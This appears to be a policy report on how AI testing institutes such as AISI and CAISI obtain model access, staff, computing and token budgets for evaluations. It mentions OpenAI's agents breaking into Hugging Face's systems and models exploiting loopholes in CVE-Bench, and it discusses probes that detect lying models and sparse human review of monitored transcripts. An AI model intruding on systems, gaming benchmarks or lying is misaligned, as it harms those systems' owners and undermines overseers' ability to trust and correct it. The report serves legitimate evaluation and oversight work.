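Capable testers can still disagree. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI shows a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. It adds that CAISI, as a US government body, probably has a political agenda. That is a fair worry, although CAISI committed to a set of tests in advance, which limits how far an agenda could steer the results. AISI found a smaller gap than CAISI did for V4-Pro, which it judged comparable on short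 hacking tasks to a closed model released five months earlier. Both institutes may be right, since CAISI covered five subjects and AISI covered only hacking. The public is better off with several capable testers than with one.

AISI's work also shows why testing can be expensive even when computing is cheap. In its longer test, The Last Ones, an agent must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro costs about as much as a cup of coffee, but experts had to build the network first. The results also need interpreting. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and AISI could not tell from its progress alone whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI also did no special elicitation on the open models, so it probably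 underestimated them slightly.

### How far one resource can replace another

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much access a tester needs, and whether a tester with little access can make up for it in other ways. They simulated audits by training small neural networks, called probes, to do three auditing tasks in place of human auditors. They varied how much access the probe had to the audited model's internals, how many queries or transcripts it received, and how many parameters it had.

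"Compute" here means the number of parameters in the auditor's tool, not the chips that run the audited model or the number of tokens that model may spend on a task.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor's question | How large is the gap between two groups' average predictions? | Has the developer passed off an answer to another query as the real one? | Did the model lie? |
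| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Access | From the prediction alone to every hidden layer | From the prediction alone to every hidden layer | From the reply text alone to hidden layers at six depths |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

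A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output. Goyal and colleagues gave the probe access to these layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.

In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average outputs for two groups. If a classifier approves 70 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other, the gap is 0.20. Goyal and colleagues trained some classifiers to have small gaps and others large ones, then measured how far the probe's estimates were from the true gaps. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small benefit from access makes sense because the gap depends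 on the classifier's outputs, which an auditor can see without looking inside.

The manipulation task gave nearly the opposite result. In this task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues made this hard to spot by choosing a similar input that the model classified the other way with about the same confidence. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

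A probe given only the model's predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the model's raw score, which reflects its confidence, raised this by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one nearest the input 0.05. Together these brought the average to about 0.69, which is still far from reliable, although that average includes probes with very little data. Beyond about 100 queries per model, extra data made little difference.

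For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies from open-weight language models. A reply counted as a lie if the instructions had told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer that it would otherwise have got right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not those instructions. Adding one hidden layer to the probe raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the AUROC by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

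This task gives the clearest example of what Goyal and colleagues mean by an "exchange rate" between resources, which is how much of one resource can make up for less of another without making the audit worse. An auditor who cannot get one combination of access, data and probe size can then ask for another that works equally well. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, so thirty times as much data almost made up for the lack of a hidden layer. With both 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the score rose to 0.98.

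More data could make up for the missing layers on Mistral, but not on the other models. In the manipulation task, neither more data nor a bigger probe helped at all when the auditor saw only predictions. Charnock and colleagues wrote that the different aspects of access do not appear substitutable, though they thought deeper access or richer information could partly offset a short access window. The simulations suggest that whether one can replace another depends on what the auditor wants to know. A regulator checking for bias might reasonably accept less access in return for more queries, but one checking whether the developer is faking its answers should not.

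Goyal and colleagues also tested the lie-detecting probes on kinds of lies absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, where the model lied by choosing a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More data usually made the results on new lies slightly worse, as did more access for some kinds of lies. Larger probes helped a little. An auditor with all the access and data a developer might grant could therefore score almost perfectly on the kinds of lies its probes were trained to detect and still miss many others.

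These are small, artificial audits. The classifiers take five inputs each, the lies come from a benchmark, and nobody tested an agent or a dangerous skill. A better method might also get more out of the same resources. The main gap for the argument about access is that the study did not vary the auditor's skill or time. The same researchers designed all the probes and knew the right answers in advance, which a real auditor would not. The results show that data and better tools can sometimes substitute for access, but not how much an expert could achieve with less access.

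### When access is the missing part

Some critics will object that access still comes first, since even the best team cannot test a model it doesn't have. The manipulation task and a real investigation both support this objection. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues recount that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. More staff would not have lifted any of these limits.

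Even tests of open-weight models can depend on special access to closed ones. When AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, they compared it with leading American models that they could run with the system-level safeguards off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, the American models averaged 76.2 per cent and Kimi K3 32.2 per cent. A group with only the public versions of those American models would have struggled to measure this gap.

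AISI itself ran short of access in the autumn of 2026. In April, it had been the only non-US government body to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In June, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by suspending access for every customer, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. These restrictions were temporary.

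On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), citing a Financial Times report, says this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Anthropic gave the model to comparable American organisations, and gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the older Mythos 5 (TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told Byrne's committee that Anthropic had made clear nobody outside the United States had the new model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

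The problem then seemed to spread. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). An unnamed senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). OpenAI declined to comment.

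As Politico described it, the request would delay AISI's tests but not forbid them. It may also explain what happened with Mythos 5.1. Mint suggests Anthropic was following the request, but Anthropic did not confirm this. If the policy already covered every new model, it did not stop AISI from testing GPT-6 Astra before release in late August.

*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed press reports on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. The next day Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models". He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Indian Express, ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access, so Narayan was not exactly announcing that access had been restored. He was confident that AISI would be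 able to test the newest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

AISI had about £360 million in government funding, and its staff and equipment were much the same in September as in April. In September it lacked access to the model, and hiring more people would not have provided it. Britain relies on voluntary agreements for access, whereas the EU has some legal power to demand it. The critics are therefore right that access was AISI's problem that month, but they are wrong about a health ministry that can download GLM-5.2 and employs nobody who could test it. Giving that ministry Mythos 5.1 as well would add very little to what its citizens know.

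Access is therefore not sufficient, but it may still matter as much as capacity, or more, and even a well-equipped tester may not publish what it finds. There is some reason to build a team before access is secure, because a team that loses access to closed models can keep working on open ones, which are only four to seven months behind on AISI's hacking tasks.

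## The staff that testing needs, and what they cost

A health ministry that had downloaded GLM-5.2 would need several kinds of people to find out whether the model could help someone attack a hospital. The British and American institutes have advertised for most of them, and their job advertisements are a good guide to who does what:

- Research scientists choose the questions, design the experiments and answer for the conclusions. Research engineers build the systems that run those experiments at scale. AISI staff can alternate between the two, according to the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement from September 2026.
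- Red teamers attack a model's safeguards, often with software they write themselves. AISI's team used a custom algorithm to send one chatbot thousands of automated prompts, The Indian Express reported.
- Cybersecurity specialists make hacking tests resemble real attacks. CAISI wanted one who could compare a model's skills with the methods of real attackers, from finding a flaw to writing code that exploits it.
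- Biologists and chemists work out what a model's skills would mean for security. The biologist CAISI was looking for would also collect test data with known answers and adapt specialised biological models for testing.
- Statisticians and measurement scientists check whether the tests themselves are sound. In CAISI's *Apply on USAJobs*, from December 2025, this includes improving benchmarks, red teaming and automated scoring.
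- Infrastructure and security engineers keep the testing software running and protect unreleased models from theft. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* post, which closed in July 2026, is one example.
- Briefers explain the results to officials, and partnership managers deal with the developers. CAISI sought a social scientist to manage its partnerships.

In practice the jobs overlap. The job description for CAISI's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* includes running tests, maintaining the software, following foreign competitors and briefing officials. The biologist also has to calculate the statistical uncertainty of the results. A small team can manage with several fewer posts this way, but a hacking expert cannot stand in for a biologist.

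### Costing a full team

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated in 2026 that the American centre would need $84 million a year to do everything that the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. The centre had about $15 million at the time.

The estimate starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the main federal pay scale in 2025. IFP multiplies this by 1.8, roughly the ratio of NIST's internal running costs to its salaries, to get a cost of $351,360 per person. Dividing IFP's cost for each of the centre's four areas of work by this cost per person gives the number of staff the money would pay for.

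| Area of work | Annual cost | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 148 |

Almost half of these people would develop tests and standards. IFP expects much of that work to come early, because a finished test can run for many years before it needs a major update, and the staff can then move to other jobs. This looks optimistic, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview already scored near the top of many of the company's most objective tests, and the American centre had to repair CVE-Bench after models found loopholes in it. The centre would probably have to keep most of its test builders.

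The remaining $32 million pays for everything else. IFP allows one support worker for every six to ten specialists, or 15 to 25 more people, at a cost of $5 million to $9 million. It adds 10 per cent to the pay bill for other overheads, then 10 per cent of the new total for contracts and grants, and 8 per cent for computing.

These rates produce a total of $74 million to $79 million, somewhat short of $84 million. To reach the published figure, the centre would need about 36 support staff, or one for every four specialists. IFP may have applied its ratio separately to several kinds of support staff, such as managers and briefers. Working backwards from $84 million gives this budget:

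| Item | Annual cost |
| --- | --- |
| 148 specialists | $52.0 million |
| About 36 support staff | $12.7 million |
| Other overheads (10% of pay) | $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants (10% of the items above) | $7.1 million |
| Computing (8% of the same base) | $5.7 million |
| Total | $84.0 million |

The flat salary is a rough assumption, and IFP acknowledges that it is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. The measurement scientist's post paid between $120,579 and $195,200. At the midpoint, the $13.7 million for monitoring and running tests would pay for about 48 people instead of 39. But IFP wants the centre to pay its senior researchers more than the normal federal maximum.

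IFP also estimated that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million, which at the same rates would pay for about 57 people instead of 184. This version could still test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as hacking and help with biological weapons. It would have little capacity to work with the intelligence agencies and would meet industry and outside experts only twice a year. The President's 2027 budget request for the centre was similar, at $27 million.

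Congress has considered both larger and smaller sums. A House bill would give the centre permanent legal standing and $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in an amendment, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

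### Is 8 per cent enough for computing?

IFP's share for computing is about $5.7 million a year. AISI estimated that a hacking run of 100 million tokens on GLM-5.2 costs $46, so this share would pay for roughly 124,000 such runs a year.

Longer tests cost much more. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single task can now take up to a billion tokens. At GLM-5.2's price, such a run would cost about $460. A test with 71 tasks and ten attempts at each, like the one behind AISI's 6,390 transcripts, would then cost about $327,000 per model. The centre could afford to test 17 models a year this way if it ran no other tests. On DeepSeek V4-Pro, the same test would cost about $8,400.

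Allowing 8 per cent for computing is probably too low for a centre that runs many long tests on expensive models, unless developers let it use those models for free. But specialists would still cost more than computing even if IFP's computing figure were four times as high, which would raise the total to about $101 million. Computing would have to cost nine times IFP's figure to match the cost of the specialists.

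### Why governments struggle to hire

A government that has the money still has to persuade people to take the jobs. These are the current salary bands at the two institutes, from AISI's September advertisement and NIST's San Francisco pay chart (NIST, 2026). The American centre has offices in San Francisco and Washington and advertises its technical posts in NIST's bands IV and V.

| Institute and grade | Annual salary |
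| --- | --- |
| AISI, level 3 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| AISI, level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| AISI, level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| AISI, level 6 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| AISI, level 7 | £145,000 |
| American centre, band IV | $133,060–$197,200 |
| American centre, band V | $184,950–$197,200 |

The highest American band spans only $12,250, so a leading researcher can earn little more than someone who has just reached that grade. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) puts median pay for software engineers at the AI companies above $500,000. The figures come from Levels.fyi, which collects pay reports from employees. Not everyone who could test a model could get such a job, but some could get far better-paid ones. The Indian Express reported that many AISI staff had given up pay packages worth millions.

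The top salaries at the two institutes are almost the same, since £145,000 was worth about $195,000 in May 2026. The American centre may still find it harder to compete for staff, because its San Francisco office is in the same city as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Federal hiring is also slow. Mahmood, whose brief was published by the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, blames rules that make agencies rank candidates rigidly and meet interview quotas. He also blames diversity programmes, but offers no evidence that these put off AI testers in particular. He adds that legal protections make managers wary of hiring anyone they might later want to dismiss. But new staff at the American centre may have to serve a trial year, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them is in the public interest.

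Security clearance requirements further reduce the number of people who can be hired. CAISI's cybersecurity post was open only to people who already held a top-secret clearance for intelligence material, which ruled out almost everyone who had not worked for the military, an intelligence agency or one of their contractors. British clearances usually require recent residence in the country, at least two years for the common ones and ten for the highest, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. Not every post at the institute requires a clearance.

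Nationality also affects whom governments can hire. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and will sponsor their visas. A 25-year-old American leads one of its red teams. The measurement scientist post in the United States was open only to American citizens.

### Ways around the rules

The American centre fills its technical posts through direct-hire authority, which lets an agency hire without rating and ranking the candidates. The government's personnel office has allowed its use for technical AI jobs until 2028. Mahmood thinks the authority helps an agency choose between applicants but does little to attract them.

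Pay is harder to fix. An agency can add a bonus of up to 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent with the personnel office's approval, but total pay normally cannot exceed $250,600. Someone on $195,200 could receive at most another $55,400. The personnel office can lift that limit for a few critical jobs. Agencies can also create "excepted" posts, which fall outside the normal hiring rules. IFP suggests these as one way to pay senior researchers above the usual cap.

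Britain pays testers much more than its civil service scale allows by adding a "technical talent allowance" to their base salary. At AISI's top level, the allowance is £70,395 on a base of £74,605. The government's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base, so it is worth about 15 per cent of total pay at that level.

The AI Security Institute says it can "operate like a startup" inside government. Candidates for its technical posts send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders. The American centre also describes itself as a startup (Smith, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*), so the label explains little. The allowance and the visas are more tangible advantages.

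Governments can also bring in staff temporarily. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, American agencies can borrow people from universities and non-profits and share the cost of their salaries with the home institution. Smith reports that the centre also takes guest researchers. The Pentagon has a similar exchange with private companies, and Mahmood wants to extend it to AI jobs across the government.

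The largest such scheme is the US Tech Force, which the personnel office announced in December 2025. It places cohorts of 1,000 fellows in federal agencies for one or two years, and more than 35,000 people expressed interest in its first month. That level of interest is encouraging, but the scheme covers all kinds of technical work, and probably few of those people could test a frontier model. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, told Congress in July 2026 that the centre should likewise recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Short terms make the pay cut easier to accept, but they also mean the centre must keep replacing people who have learned how its tests work. ABC News reported that by November the centre had lost staff and had no permanent leader.

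### Borrowing specialists

A testing centre can draw on experts employed elsewhere. In November 2024, the American institute set up a taskforce, TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), to share specialists between agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part.

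The institute chairs the taskforce, and each member contributes expertise, equipment and other resources. Together they develop tests, assess risks to national security and carry out red teaming. According to NIST, evaluators from other agencies can also join the centre's tests of developers' models and regularly give feedback on them. For example, a nuclear laboratory could supply a physicist who knows which details of a weapon design are dangerous and probably already has clearance to discuss them.

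Borrowing experts from other agencies saves money as well as time. IFP assumes that the Energy Department or Homeland Security will help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so its figure of 148 specialists does not include everyone the work needs. A small country without weapons laboratories could not make the same saving. Borrowed experts also have other jobs, and their own agencies may need them most in the same week that a developer offers a new model for testing.

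### How much of the work AI can do

A finance minister might reasonably ask why a testing centre needs 148 specialists when AI agents can write code, run experiments and read transcripts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that agents at the leading developers already create data and environments for tests, and filter, summarise and analyse the results. People review very little of what the developers' own agents do. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. These figures are for everyday monitoring, not the testing of a new model, but they show how little human review one developer accepts, which may be less than is safe.

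Grading answers is one task that AI does well. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis tasks, human reviewers regraded 450 answers without seeing the AI grader's grades. They agreed with it on 419. The AI grader was somewhat too lenient, since it passed 22 answers that the reviewers thought were wrong and failed only 9 that they thought were right.

Finding flaws in a test is harder. Mohl and colleagues, two of whom work at AISI, built AI scanners to read transcripts for four problems: access to the answer, broken tools, tasks a model could pass by guessing, and unclear instructions about the answer's format. The scanners found real flaws in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people would probably have missed when reading a random sample. They also missed some flaws, and their accuracy varied considerably by benchmark, type of flaw and the model behind the scanner.

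The study also explains why an unreliable scanner can still be useful. Suppose 5 per cent of a benchmark's transcripts contain a flaw, and a person notices 80 per cent of the flaws. The person then has a 4 per cent chance of finding a flaw in each transcript, and only about a 5 per cent chance of finding none in 75 transcripts (0.96 to the power of 75). A scanner that detects only half the flaws needs about 120 transcripts to do as well, but scanning the extra 45 costs very little. At AISI's prices, scanning all 6,390 of its transcripts for one kind of statement would cost about £2,100, less than two days of an American specialist's time at IFP's rate.

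The calculation assumes that the scanner misses flaws at random. If it always misses one kind of flaw, more transcripts will not help, and somebody has to find out what it misses. In this study, people did that work by defining each flaw, labelling about 1,500 transcripts, settling unclear cases as a group, and planting artificial flaws because natural ones were too rare to develop the scanners on. They could see the scanners' output when they checked the final results, which may have made the scanners look more accurate than they were.

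Newer models would probably do better. The scanners ran on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were not their developers' strongest models, and Mohl and colleagues did not try to maximise the scanners' performance. AI could therefore take over much of the work of the 39 people in IFP's plan who monitor AI and run tests, and some of the test building. People would still have to decide which questions matter to a minister, check surprising findings, negotiate with developers and take responsibility for the advice. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 also produced many of the transcripts that they later scanned. Even with better models, an institute that worked this way would be relying on developers' products to check those same products, so it would need staff who could spot the scanners' mistakes.

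### Moving between developers and government

The people who know most about frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. AISI advertises that it employs senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it could hardly do its work without them. But they may own shares in a company whose models they test, have friends there, or hope to work there again.

Owning shares is the easiest of these conflicts to deal with. American officials generally have to sell most of their holdings in technology companies, according to Mahmood, and new staff at the centre must file a confidential statement of their finances within 30 days. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI and was an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining. The sale was costly, since the company's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026. Requiring every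 recruit to sell such shares will put off some of the best-qualified ones.

Governments can also be too suspicious of a recruit's past. Collin Burns became director of the American centre in April 2026 and left within a week. The White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. But Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes, so the decision may have been more about politics than conflicts of interest. If a past job at a developer disqualifies someone, the centre loses many of the people it most needs to recruit.

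Movement in the other direction is harder to control. In September 2026, Matt Clifford resigned as chair of ARIA, a British agency that funds research, after taking a job at Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that members of Parliament wanted to know how officials had cleared him to hold both positions. ARIA does not test models for the government, and neither this case nor the others shows that anyone softened a test result. But a tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to avoid offending it, even after selling any shares in it.

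A government could ban testers from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave, or keep them from testing the models of a likely future employer. Either rule would make recruitment harder, because a tour of duty appeals to people who expect to return to industry. Mahmood's proposed Tech Force Reserve would create a more direct conflict of interest. Its members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs, so a developer's employee could test that company's models or a competitor's unless there were strict rules on who tests what.

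## Time, computing and secure equipment

Even a well-staffed team can underrate a model if it ends each run too soon. Every step an agent takes on a hacking task uses tokens. If the agent reaches the tester's token cap before finishing, the run stops and scores zero, just as it would if the agent had no idea what to do. A score from capped runs is therefore a minimum, and testers can't tell from the score alone how much more the model could do.

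For a long time, testers set modest caps on agents' budgets and missed little by doing so, because older agents lost track of their own work or could not recover from a mistake. A bigger budget mostly led to more failures at a higher cost.

### What larger budgets revealed

AISI and Irregular, an Israeli testing firm, found in March 2026 that this had changed. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a selection of its own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. When an agent's record of its work grew too long to process at once, AISI's software let the agent continue from a shortened version.

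Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If one doubling adds four points, adding 20 points takes five doublings, or 32 times the budget.

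AISI warns that a model with a 5 per cent success rate on a budget of 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, enough to change a decision about risk. It also acknowledges that its samples were too small to estimate the true rates precisely, and that the study covered only hacking.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by AISI staff and academic colleagues, covered other fields. It tested three Anthropic models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right.

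| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain over the usual budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
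| HealthBench, hard version (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied a great deal, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so neither figure is precise. The gains in software were small, but McFadyen and colleagues measured them from the top of the usual range. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 per cent. Both results can hold, because testers who already allow many millions of tokens for software tasks have captured most of the gain that is still available to those at the bottom of the range.

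McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's results from two hacking tests, which brought the study to 12 models and seven benchmarks. On AISI's 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network described earlier, no model finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Part of the gain elsewhere came from the scoring, which counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether it was right, and only 9 when it did not. That kind of feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker usually finds out whether a break-in worked. Someone asking a chatbot about a symptom gets no such feedback, so a score based on the best of many answers would overstate the model's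 performance.

### How the budget changes the forecast

The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI measures a model's 80 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing. For the best models on its short hacking tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A minister relying on the test with the smaller budget would have wrongly concluded that the models could not do a full day of a hacker's work.

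Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token cap cuts them off first. AISI roughly estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. Newer models can attempt longer tasks, so keeping the same cap lowers their measured performance the most. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend line for time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. With that steeper trend, a time horizon that seemed to double every five months would double in about three.

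Models can use more tokens per run without becoming more wasteful. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two causes of rising costs. Models are completing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, and they may be spending more relative to the human cost of the same task. The first cause is probably more worrying for a tester concerned about attacks, because a long attack that costs far less than a human expert's time is still cheap for the attacker.

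McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish the whole curve of performance against budget. The upper end shows what a well-funded attacker could do, and the lower end shows what one with little money could do. From a score at one budget, a government learns about only one of these attackers, and evaluators often don't report which.

### What a test costs to run

In the March study, a run with a cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI did not give a price for smaller caps, but if cost rises in proportion to tokens, a cap of 2.5 million would bring the average to between 50 cents and $3. A tester who made five attempts at each of 71 tasks, the number in AISI's suite, would need 355 runs.

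| | Cap of 2.5 million tokens | Cap of 50 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs (71 tasks × 5 attempts) | 355 | 355 |
| Average cost per run | $0.50–$3 | about $10 |
| Cost of testing one model | about $180–$1,070 | about $3,550 |

At these prices the larger budget is easily worth it, because almost any institute can afford to spend a few thousand dollars to find the tasks that models solve only late in a run. But testers rarely run a set of tasks just once. Trying four different prompts and tool set-ups would cost about $14,000, and comparing ten models that way would cost $142,000.

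The hardest tests cost more per run. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra typically used 73.1 million tokens per run, which cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, its 12 runs cost about $2,000 for a single task. If all 71 tasks in the example were this demanding, testing one model would cost about $60,000.

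Even so, the tokens cost far less than building Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI spent five months building the network with help from the security company SpecterOps. At IFP's American rate, one specialist costs about $146,000 over five months, more than 70 times the price of those 12 runs, and the project surely needed more than one specialist.

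Testers also have to decide when a larger budget stops being useful. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a $1 run succeeds once in 50 attempts, a $10 run three times in ten, and a $50 run four times in ten. Each success then costs $50, $33 and $125 respectively. The middle budget is the best value, and beyond it the tester mostly pays for agents that have already made a fatal mistake. Cost per success is a sensible guide to what an ordinary criminal might spend, but a poor guide to what a hostile state might spend, because a state may care very little about the price.

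### Why money cannot buy back time

A typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours. The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A tester with more money can start more runs at once but cannot make each run finish sooner.

Splitting one long run into many short ones doesn't help much either. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches with the same number of tokens. Separate short attempts worked best on exam questions and medical conversations, where nothing carries over from one attempt to the next. They worked worst on tasks where the agent changes files or runs programs and builds on the results, as it would when hacking a network.

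Long runs are especially awkward for exploratory testing, because each round has to wait for the last one to finish. If each run takes 42.6 hours, a team can finish at most three rounds in a week, even if somebody reads each transcript as soon as it is ready. A mistake in the set-up could waste one of those rounds.

Developers often allow about that long, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Twelve typical runs back to back would have taken nearly eight days, so AISI must have run several at the same time. OpenAI released the model in mid-November, about two weeks before the results became public.

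In that test, AISI did not measure how much the model could help a human attacker, and no security team, human or AI, tried to stop the attack. AISI also expects that better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. Some of these gaps come from the test's design, and more days with the model would not have closed them. But a study of human attackers needs volunteers and several weeks, so AISI could not have done one between 10 and 13 November.

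AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, which shows how fast a prepared team can publish. Testing may well have begun before the announcement, so the six days don't measure how long it took. AISI had no time with Mythos 5.1 before its launch.

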